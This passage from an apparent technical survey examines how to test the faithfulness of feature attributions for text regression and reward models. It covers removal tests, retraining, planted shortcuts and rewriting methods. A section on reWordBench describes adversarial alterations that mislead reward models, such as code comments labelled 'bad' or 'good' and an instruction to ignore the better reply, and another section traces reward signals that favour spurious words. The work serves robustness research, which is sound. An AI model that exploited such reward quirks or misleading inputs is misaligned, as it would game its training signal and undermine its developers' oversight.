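The ratios become unstable when phrases that raise the prediction cancel out phrases that lower it, because f(N) is then close to f(∅). Dividing by a fixed scale, such as the standard deviation of the forecasts for all test documents, avoids this. Phrases within R can also cancel out. If R contains one phrase worth +3 and another worth −3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged even though the attribution is correct, so it is better to test positive and negative phrases separately.

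A deletion curve shows how the prediction changes as phrases are removed one at a time in order of attribution. For example, an additive model might predict 5 for an empty text and 7 for a text with three phrases worth +3, +1 and −2. Removing the phrases from most positive to most negative gives predictions of 7, 4, 3 and 5. The curve falls as the positive phrases are removed, then rises when the negative one is removed. Ordering the phrases by absolute size gives 7, 4, 6 and 5, which is harder to read.

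### A good ranking with poor predictions

Deletion curves depend only on how the attributions rank the phrases. To test the attribution values, one can use them as the weights of an additive surrogate and compare its predictions with the model's outputs on randomly masked texts. The R² scores for SPEX come from this kind of comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" for how closely a surrogate reproduces a model's decisions, and R² is a natural measure of it for numerical outputs.

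The toy review has only four versions, so no sampling is necessary. Their forecasts above $10 million are 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.6, and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.72. The least-squares surrogate misses each forecast by 0.1, so its squared errors add up to 0.04 and

R² = 1 − 0.04 / 0.72 = 0.94

The table compares it with three other surrogates.

| Source of the weights | Intercept | sequel | flick | R² |
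|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Shapley values | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Single removal | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values, doubled | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.89 |

All four attributions rank "sequel" first, so they have the same deletion curve. The single-removal surrogate is exactly right for three of the four versions and errs only on the one that lacks both words. The doubled Shapley values do worse than predicting 1.6 every time.

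A high R² doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. If one phrase accounts for 95 percent of the variation, a surrogate with the right weight for that phrase and negligible weights for the others reaches an R² of about 0.95, however it ranks the others.

### Why removal tests favor removal methods

Single removal ranks first the phrase whose removal changes the prediction most, and comprehensiveness measures the same change. If both use the same replacement and R contains only one phrase, we know before running the test that no other method can beat single removal. This is no longer guaranteed when R contains several phrases, because phrases interact, but methods such as LIME still have an advantage because they were fitted to the kind of damaged text used in the test. The original evaluation of input marginalization, which Pham and colleagues criticized, had the same problem.

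Testing attributions by removing text favors methods that also compute them by removing text. This matters when a researcher uses the score to argue that removal methods are generally more faithful than gradient methods. A win for a gradient method is then stronger evidence than a win for a removal method. Using one replacement for the removed text when computing attributions and another when testing them reduces the removal methods' advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The advantage is not a concern for someone who only wants to know how a forecast will change if a phrase is cut, because the removal test measures exactly that.

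Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests also assume that the parts of a text contribute independently, which is often false for a neural network. They don't endorse this assumption, but they also argue against rejecting a method because of one counterexample. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be inaccurate for some input. They would prefer to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

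### Random attributions as a yardstick

A removal score also needs a baseline, because deleting random words changes the prediction too. Chrysostomou and Aletras show how misleading a score can be without one. They trained BERT classifiers on six sets of reviews and tested each on its own kind of review and two others. Their five attribution methods are based on gradients, attention or the activity of the network's units. None removes words, so the circularity doesn't affect the comparison.

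Comprehensiveness often went up on unfamiliar reviews, where attributions had been expected to become less faithful. The table gives normalized comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Test reviews | Random words | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention |
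|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (film, single sentences) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (film, full reviews) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT's lead over random words is 0.04 in every row. Its score rises from 0.16 to 0.23 only because the classifier had become more sensitive to missing words of any kind. In another case, where a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLIFT 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Only scaled attention beat random words in every comparison.

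Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar texts only if it beats random attributions, and measuring its faithfulness by how far it beats them. This advice applies equally to regression, where missingness bias can change a forecast no matter which words are removed. Each random set of words should be the same size as the set it is compared with.

### Tests with a known answer

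One can also test an attribution method on texts built so that the words that should matter are known in advance. Poerner and colleagues distrust word-deletion tests because the broken sentences may themselves affect the model. They instead join ten intact sentences from different texts into a hybrid document, and a method succeeds if the word it scores highest comes from a text with the predicted label.

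The best method was LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that runs the network on 3,000 excerpts of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. Across five types of network, it succeeded in 91 to 94 percent of cases on Yelp reviews and 83 to 89 percent on newsgroup posts. Deleting one word at a time succeeded in 61 to 87 percent of cases on Yelp and 54 to 82 percent on newsgroups, while choosing words at random succeeded in about 68 percent and 21 percent. When LIMSSE used only the predicted class of each excerpt instead of the numerical score, its success rate fell to between 78 and 84 percent on both datasets. Its better results with numerical scores are encouraging for regression, where the output is always a number.

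A second test gave nearly the opposite ranking. The networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, so the top-scoring word should be the subject. Replacing one word at a time with zeros found the subject in 85 to 91 percent of cases, about as often as the best methods. LIMSSE found it in 62 to 67 percent, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb, because its excerpts are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. Replacing single words probably did well on this test because one word usually determines the answer.

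A hybrid test for regression could join sentences from reviews of a hit and a flop, then check whether the phrases with the most positive attributions come from the hit's reviews. This would be less reliable than the original test, because a sentence from a rave review is usually positive, while a sentence from a review of a hit may contain nothing that suggests high revenue. It would also check only where the top phrases came from, not the size of their effects.

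### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) gave their models a specific pattern to learn by inserting invented tokens, found nowhere in the original data, into copies of existing texts and labelling each copy by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token determines the label. In the second, it does so only if another invented token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The altered copies made each dataset 20 percent larger.

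They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts containing the shortcut, models trained with it were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over three datasets. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient for a word's vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual text. The table shows its results with the best reference for each network. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

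| Method | Network | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient norm | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

LIME, the only one of these methods that alters the text, found single tokens almost perfectly but missed about a quarter of the tokens in the two-token rules. It usually did better when it replaced tokens with the unknown-word token than with BERT's mask token, perhaps because the task's training data contained the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

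The gradient norm clearly outperformed the other methods on BERT, although it had done badly on the hybrid documents of Poerner and colleagues. They used older networks, and those documents also contain evidence both for and against the predicted class, which the gradient norm can't tell apart because it is never negative. For the same reason, it can't show whether a phrase raises or lowers a forecast, so its success on BERT is of limited use for regression.

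Bastings and colleagues tested only binary classifiers, but a regression version of their test could be more informative because the planted effect can have a known size. One could insert an invented word into copies of some training reviews and add $5 million to the revenue paired with each copy. If inserting the word into new reviews raises the network's forecasts by about $5 million, an attribution should rank the word first and recover that amount. Single removal would pass this test automatically, since deleting the planted word restores the original review. A harder test would plant the word twice, or plant two words that raise revenue only together.

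Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. An attribution method that finds one decisive token may do worse when the prediction depends on many weak cues.

### Retraining after removal

Removing words can mislead because the model has never seen texts with gaps, but one can train a new model on such texts. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the pixels that the attributions ranked as most important with a neutral value in every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates better attributions, provided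 that removing random pixels reduces accuracy less.

When a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, the accuracy of the existing network fell from 77 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images still reached 64 percent. Most of the first drop was therefore due to the unfamiliar input and not to lost information. In tests with retraining, simple gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random choice at identifying important pixels.

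ROAR can miss a phrase that the model uses if another phrase carries the same information. Suppose "sequel" and "franchise" always occur together and the original network uses only "sequel". If the attribution is correct, ROAR removes "sequel", but the retrained network learns to use "franchise" instead and the error stays the same. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the attributions after each round of removal and retraining. In the second round, the new attribution identifies "franchise", and removing it raises the error.

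Madsen and colleagues applied this recursive version to eight text datasets, masking another 10 percent of the tokens in each round. A method scores 0 when masking the tokens it ranks highest hurts performance no more than masking random tokens, and 100 percent when it immediately reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 57 percent for RoBERTa and −14 percent for an LSTM. On a synthetic reasoning task with RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored −28 percent and the plain gradient scored 34 percent. No method was best in every case, so they recommend testing methods anew for each model and task. None of the four attribution methods they tested works by removing words, and they left out SHAP because it would have taken too much computation.

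Some of their results may be too low because of leakage. They calculated attributions for the correct label, so "bad" might be masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones, where its presence would reveal the label. In regression, one can attribute the forecast without knowing the true outcome, and the masks then add no information about the outcome beyond what is in the text.

Retraining tests the data as well as the model because the new network's error depends on what the remaining text reveals about the outcome. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a faithful one. In their example, only the first of two features predicts the outcome. If a model relies on the second, a faithful attribution names the second, but removing it does not increase the retrained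 network's error. An attribution that names the first feature for every model gets a perfect score.

They found the same effect in photographs. Blurring the attributions can't add information about the model, yet it lowered the retrained network's average accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring causes connected patches to be removed, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71 percent accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28 percent accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Song and colleagues did not test text, but a similar bias could favor methods that score whole phrases or sentences over methods that score single words. Random phrases of the same length would then be a fairer comparison than random words.

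ROAR also can't evaluate the attributions of one particular trained network, which is what the developer of a reward model needs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive procedure but drops the retraining. It trains the model on partly masked texts from the start, so that masked text is not unusual input, and checks at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. Like the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues, this method doesn't help with a model already in use.

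### Words, pairs and spans

Researchers usually compare attributions for single words only with each other, and do the same for pairs. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested both types together, along with attributions for pairs of longer spans. They produced each type using Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, of which only Shapley values involve altering the input. Because the types cover different numbers of words, they removed the same number of words for each type.

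Sun and colleagues made 12 comparisons using BERT and a similar model, BART, on two tasks that involve comparing two passages. Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs had the highest sufficiency in seven, and also agreed better with human annotations than single words did. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include words that make sense to a reader but don't contribute to the prediction, so the attributions people find most natural are not always the most faithful.

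Their faithfulness scores count how often the predicted label changes. A removal that lowers the model's confidence from 99 to 51 percent therefore does not affect the score, while one that lowers it from 51 to 49 percent may count in full. A regression version would have to use the size of the change in the prediction, and could give different results.

### Position and word preferences

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. To test whether the methods themselves are biased, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn. Over many texts, an unbiased method should be equally likely to rank any position and any kind of token highest.

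They compared six methods on BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, training each model with ten random seeds. The table shows the distance between the observed distribution and an even one for four of the methods, averaged over three datasets. A distance of 0 means no bias, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Alters the input | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
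|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | yes | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| PartitionSHAP | yes | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | no | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | no | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The plain gradient was the most biased, but methods that alter the input were also biased. Some of the bias may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels could actually respond more to its first token. The models can't explain all of it, because the methods disagreed about the same network. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased. An outlying method is therefore more suspect, but several methods can agree and all be wrong.

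Kamp and colleagues also found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method and did not reveal the gradient's strong bias. They consider the two measures unsuitable for detecting bias in models that have learned little. But the near-zero scores are correct, because no token had much effect on these models. The problem is looking only at the top-ranked token, since some token always ranks first. Reporting the size of that token's effect alongside a random token's would show that the ranking is meaningless.

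In a further test, the classifiers learned to detect statements about causes almost perfectly. Each text joined three sentences, which Kamp and colleagues presented in all six orders, so the most important sentence should come first, second and third equally often. For texts about causes, the position bias of ModernBERT's attributions was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with PartitionSHAP.

All of these experiments on text used classifiers. They give good reasons to distrust some methods, but they don't show which method is most faithful for a model that predicts revenue or a reward.

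### The impossibility theorem

Some questions cannot be answered reliably from attributions alone, however well a method does in tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves this for methods that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms, such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

In the simplest case, the reward depends on only one feature, such as the number of exclamation marks in a reply. A complete method has to attribute to this feature the whole difference between the reply's reward and the average reward of the reference texts. If a reply with five exclamation marks gets a reward of 2.0 and the average is 1.2, the attribution is +0.8, regardless of whether a sixth exclamation mark would raise or lower the reward.

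The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any attribution value and any behavior near the given input, some model has both. So if a rule uses only the attribution and has to work for every model in the class, it can't distinguish two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling, more reliably than a coin toss.

The theorem requires that the feature can take many values, that the reference includes values outside the neighborhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as large neural networks are. A phrase that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deleting it, but a similar problem is easy to construct. In the toy review, "flick" has a Shapley value of 0.2, the average of an effect of 0.4 without "sequel" and 0 with it. A model in which those effects were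 1.4 and −1.0 would give "flick" the same Shapley value, but deleting the word from the full review would raise that model's forecast by $1 million.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, however, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying features that don't matter. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. One of the tabular datasets had a numerical outcome, the age of abalone, and none of the data was text.

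*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Scores for separate features can fail even when the function contains only one group of correlated features, and scores for groups can succeed in such cases. This supports treating a phrase such as "never fails" as one unit, if one knows which words belong together.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also suggests choosing a narrow question and querying the model directly. To test whether an output is sensitive to a feature, one can change the feature at random many times and see whether the output changes. If at least a share q of the possible changes would reveal the effect, n random changes detect it with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 percent, 230 changes are enough for a 90 percent chance of detection. The paper guarantees a minimum q by assuming a limit on how fast the output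 can change. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, and the paper's example with ten features needs about 20,000.

For text, the narrowest questions take only a few runs of the model. Two runs show exactly how much a forecast changes when "this series" is deleted from one review. No number of random edits can settle with certainty the much broader question of whether the phrase would matter in any possible review.

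## What have these methods shown about models that score text today?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies to prompts, a reward model gives each reply a single score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a word raises the score whether or not it improves the reply, the language model learns to use that word more often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to replies containing either word than to other replies to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent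 of its uses of "goblin". As use of the words rose in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, it also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions.

OpenAI compared different replies, so the word "goblin" itself may not have raised the reward. Perhaps whimsical replies scored higher and also tended to contain goblins. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in each reply and scoring it again would show whether the word itself mattered. The answer matters for repairing the reward signal, but less for the signal's effect on training, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring reply.

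### Every token as a reply

As of early 2025, no major developer had released a reward model, so researchers mostly study smaller public ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these, with 2 to 27 billion weights, that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Gemma 2.

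Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and other spellings of "love", and to "felicity", followed by "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to words for rape and murder, "Hitler" and several slurs. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score.

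To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website that shows visitors two items and asks which they rank higher. It had 1.8 million choices covering more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two models therefore agreed on about 78 percent of pairs, and a model and the users on about 65 percent. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that reward models learn to reject. The website's users are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain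 such a large gap.

Changing "greatest" to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but did not fully reverse the ranking. Code fragments scored low on both prompts, while "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both. More frequent words also tended to get higher scores, which Christian and colleagues compare to people's liking for familiar things, though the evidence is mixed. On a prompt asking for the "best" thing, the association was significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. On the "worst" prompt, the same control raised the number of models with a significant association from seven to eight.

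Scoring a word alone requires no choice of replacement and allows an exhaustive search. But it measures f({i}), the score of a reply that contains only that word, whereas removal measures f(N) − f(N∖{i}), the word's effect in a particular reply. The two can differ, as in the toy review, where "flick" added $0.4 million alone but nothing next to "sequel". A low score for "homosexuals" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show that the word lowers the score of a reply about marriage law. Testing that would require editing such replies.

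Context matters a lot even in very short replies. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences of two or three tokens, using gradients to choose which token to swap. For the smallest model, "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after scored 9.4. No single token scored above 4.6 on the same prompt, so the punctuation added at least 4.8 to the word's score.

### Rewriting replies one attribute at a time

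Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, took pairs of complete replies to the same prompt and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picked out the relevant words, then made the higher-scoring reply worse or the lower-scoring reply better, mainly by changing those words. If the rewritten reply's score moved past that of the other original reply, the rewrite was a counterfactual; otherwise it was a semifactual.

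They tested three public reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights on 150 pairs of replies from each of three datasets. They found counterfactuals for both replies in 69 and 80 percent of pairs in the two datasets of short replies, and in 33 percent of pairs in the dataset of long replies. Two simpler rewriting methods never exceeded 26 percent. Those methods mostly failed at making the lower-scoring reply better, which they had not been instructed to do. They were about as good as the main method at making the higher-scoring reply worse, and better on one dataset.

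Jiang and colleagues then calculated how often each attribute reversed the order, using up to 500 pairs per dataset. On questions about harmful activities, one model responded most to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the reply declined to answer, as one would expect, since it was the only one of the three trained on that dataset. In one example, the same model gave a higher reward to a refusal to help with betting on dog fights after GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful. Two larger models, with 8 billion weights, also rewarded disrespectful rewrites.

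Whether a rewrite reverses the order of two replies depends on the gap between their rewards as well as on the attribute. A rewrite that lowers a reward by 1.5 reverses the order if the original gap was 1 but not if it was 2. Averaging the changes in reward would avoid this problem. The size of the rewrites is a harder problem. The word-level edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts, averaged 0.65 for replies about harmful activities. A reply rewritten to be less helpful may also be shorter, vaguer and better spelled, and the change in reward includes the effects of all these differences.

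### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address these side effects by never comparing a rewrite with the original. They have GPT-4o change an attribute, then ask it to change the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites. For a reply y that has the attribute, the effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). If GPT-4o corrects typos whenever it rewrites a text, both rewrites are free of typos and the effect of the correction cancels out.

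Researchers tested whether starting with a vowel raises a film review's reward. The true effect should be about zero. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and incidentally corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Changing the opening back to a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole collection, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the number of typos increased, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly negative.

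In the other test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should also be close to zero. Rewriting twice gave an estimate near zero again, even when most of the long reviews were positive. But because the true effect was about zero in both tests, a method that always returned zero would have passed them too. A test with a planted effect of known size would show whether rewriting twice also recovers nonzero effects.

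Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward must be additive, with no interaction between the side effects and the rest of the reply. The second condition is doubtful for a neural network. Suppose politeness adds 2 points to a well-spelled reply but only 0.5 to one full of typos. If every rewrite corrects the typos, the method gives an estimate of 2 points for all replies, which is too high for the originals that had typos.

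They also applied the method to several leading public reward models. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the differences in average reward between replies with and without each attribute. They conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long replies may be mostly an artifact of comparing these averages. Rewriting is affordable, at about $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews.

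RATE measures the effect of general attributes, but the same idea could work for a phrase. To measure the effect of "I'm sorry" in a reply, one would have a language model remove the phrase and smooth the sentence, then put the phrase back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Because both texts are rewrites, any other content that rewriting introduces would affect the comparison less.

### Changes that should make no difference

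*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested changes in wording that should not affect which of two replies ranks higher. It applied 28 kinds of alteration to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code, and measured how often ten leading reward models still gave the better reply the higher score.

Accuracy fell for all kinds of models, in some cases below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, for example, the correct solution always presents its answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so part of its original accuracy came from responding to the formatting. Of the seven models with a numerical output, the one that was most accurate on the original inputs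 was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 alterations.

Some of the alterations are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. Another places the better reply in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Ordinary paraphrases reduced accuracy less. On ordinary conversations, the accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves fell by 5 points with paraphrases and by an average of 15 points across all the alterations.

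They also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by training it to minimize

(R(y) − s)² + 10 · (R(y) − R(y′))²

where s is the score that people gave reply y, and y′ is a paraphrase of y. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Prompts | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, altered text | New model, original text | New model, altered text |
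|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new model was less accurate on the original pairs but more accurate on altered ones, except for safety. When Wu and colleagues used each model to select or train on the best of 64 replies, a language model judge preferred the new model's results in up to 59 percent of cases.

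These results also suggest scoring a few paraphrases of a reply alongside the edited version, to see how large a phrase's effect must be to exceed the variation from rewording. If paraphrases typically change the reward by 0.5, an effect of 0.2 from replacing one phrase may reflect the particular wording rather than the phrase's meaning.

### Attributions as rewards for single tokens

When a language model learns to solve mathematical problems, the usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct step and a mistake in the same solution receive equal credit. A process reward model is more specific because it scores each step, but a step can contain hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use attributions to divide the credit further. Their method, updated in October 2026, starts from single removal, with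 the padding token as the replacement. To avoid a separate run for each token, they approximate the token's effect on the reward, Iᵢ, with a gradient:

Iᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e₀)

Here eᵢ is the token's vector, e₀ is that of the padding token, and ∇ᵢR is the gradient of the reward with respect to eᵢ. The reward for token i in a step with reward Rₛ is then

Rₛ + 0.5 · wᵢ · Rₛ, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

Suppose a step has a reward of 0.8, and its three tokens have influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the token rewards are 1.04, 0.92 and 0.84. The second token lowered the step's reward, yet it gets more credit than the third, which raised it.

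Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the sign, which would give the second token 0.68, but it performed worse. They suggest this is because positive and negative influences may be unbalanced within a step, and they leave better use of the sign to future work. They therefore dropped the sign because of the training results, not because of a theory about which tokens should get credit.

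The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of math problems after training with different rewards. The last three rows use the token rewards without the sign but change the replacement.

| Reward | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and steps | 50.6 |
| Token rewards without the sign | 53.8 |
| Token rewards with the sign | 52.6 |
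| Replacement: average of all token vectors | 52.5 |
| Replacement: zero vector | 51.4 |
| Replacement: marker that ends a reply | 50.3 |

The method outperformed rewarding only the final answer in all 40 combinations of model and test set, with average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 percentage points across the language models. In one experiment, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in a quarter to a third of the steps. On a mixture of mathematics and programming, it averaged 40.7 percent, compared with 38.4 for the better of two earlier methods for rewarding tokens.

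These gains are substantial, but they don't establish that the attributions are faithful. Discarding the sign improved training, even though it makes an attribution less informative about the reward model by hiding whether a token raised or lowered the score. Even a perfectly faithful attribution would harm training if the process reward model were wrong about which steps are correct. With a weaker process reward model, accuracy was only 50.0 percent.

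The size of the gain is also surprising given the formula. The weights in a step sum to 1, so in a step of 200 tokens the average token's reward changes by only 0.25 percent. The redistribution can matter much only if a few tokens have most of the influence. One could test this by shuffling the influences among the tokens of each step and training again. The gain from redistribution disappeared with the end-of-reply marker, which is some evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Faithfulness would be simpler to test. One could replace each token in a sample of solutions, run the reward model every time, and compare the exact changes with the gradient estimates. None of the published ablations makes this comparison.

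### Risk scores for company filings

A general-purpose language model can also act as a regression model if it is prompted to give a number. In one example, Chen and Guo gave GPT-5.2 the section of annual reports in which US companies must disclose their main risks, and asked it to rate the risk described from 0 (none) to 10 (extremely high). This section often runs to more than a dozen pages, so they treated all the text under one heading, such as "Credit Risks", as a single unit. A large US company has about five such headings on average, which gives 32 combinations of headings to keep or remove, few enough to calculate Shapley values without sampling. They repeated the calculation 30 times because GPT-5.2's scores vary between runs.

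The sample was three companies. For two banks, the baseline was an empty text. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report and Wells Fargo's 2024 report each received an average score of 10.0, which was divided among the headings in each report as follows:

| Silicon Valley Bank | Attribution | Wells Fargo | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | Economy, markets, interest rates and liquidity | 2.32 |
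| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | Credit | 2.16 |
| Operational | 1.02 | Regulatory | 2.11 |
| Legal and regulatory | 1.01 | Operational, strategic and legal | 1.59 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | Mortgage business | 1.16 |
| General | 0.22 | Competitive | 0.36 |
| – | – | Financial reporting | 0.30 |

For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report, so the attributions reflect what changed between 2020 and 2021. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which Chen and Guo link to an acquisition and the debt that financed it. The economy contributed −0.70, as the pandemic became less of a threat.

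They consider the results consistent with each company's history. Wells Fargo has been under close regulatory scrutiny since a scandal over fake accounts in 2016, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But Silicon Valley Bank collapsed mainly because of rising interest rates and a run on its deposits. These belong under market and liquidity risks, a heading that came second to credit. GPT-5.2 may also have learned about the collapse from its training data. Removing the bank's name and other identifying details from the report would be a simple way to reduce this problem.

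Both banks received the maximum score, although only one of them failed. Capping the score also affects the attributions. If two headings would each score 9 alone but can only reach 10 together, each gets a Shapley value of 5, and neither value reflects the severity of the risk under that heading alone.

In the first of two checks, Chen and Guo tested whether the headings kept the same ranking across the 30 runs. They did when their attributions were far apart. For Silicon Valley Bank, the top two headings never changed places, while the three with values near 1 typically moved by about one rank. The 95 percent confidence intervals are narrow, for example 3.92 to 4.15 for the bank's credit risks. But they reflect only the variation between runs with the same model, instructions and text, and a different model might give quite different values.

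The second check removed headings in order of attribution. Removing the highest-ranked headings changed the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. This shows that the ranking broadly matches GPT-5.2's responses to missing text, but the test favors the method because it removes text in the same way as the Shapley calculation. The check also included no comparison with randomly ranked headings and no text for which the correct attribution was known. A stronger test would add one serious risk under a single heading, such as the loss of a bank's largest depositor, and check whether the method attributes the increase in the score to that heading.
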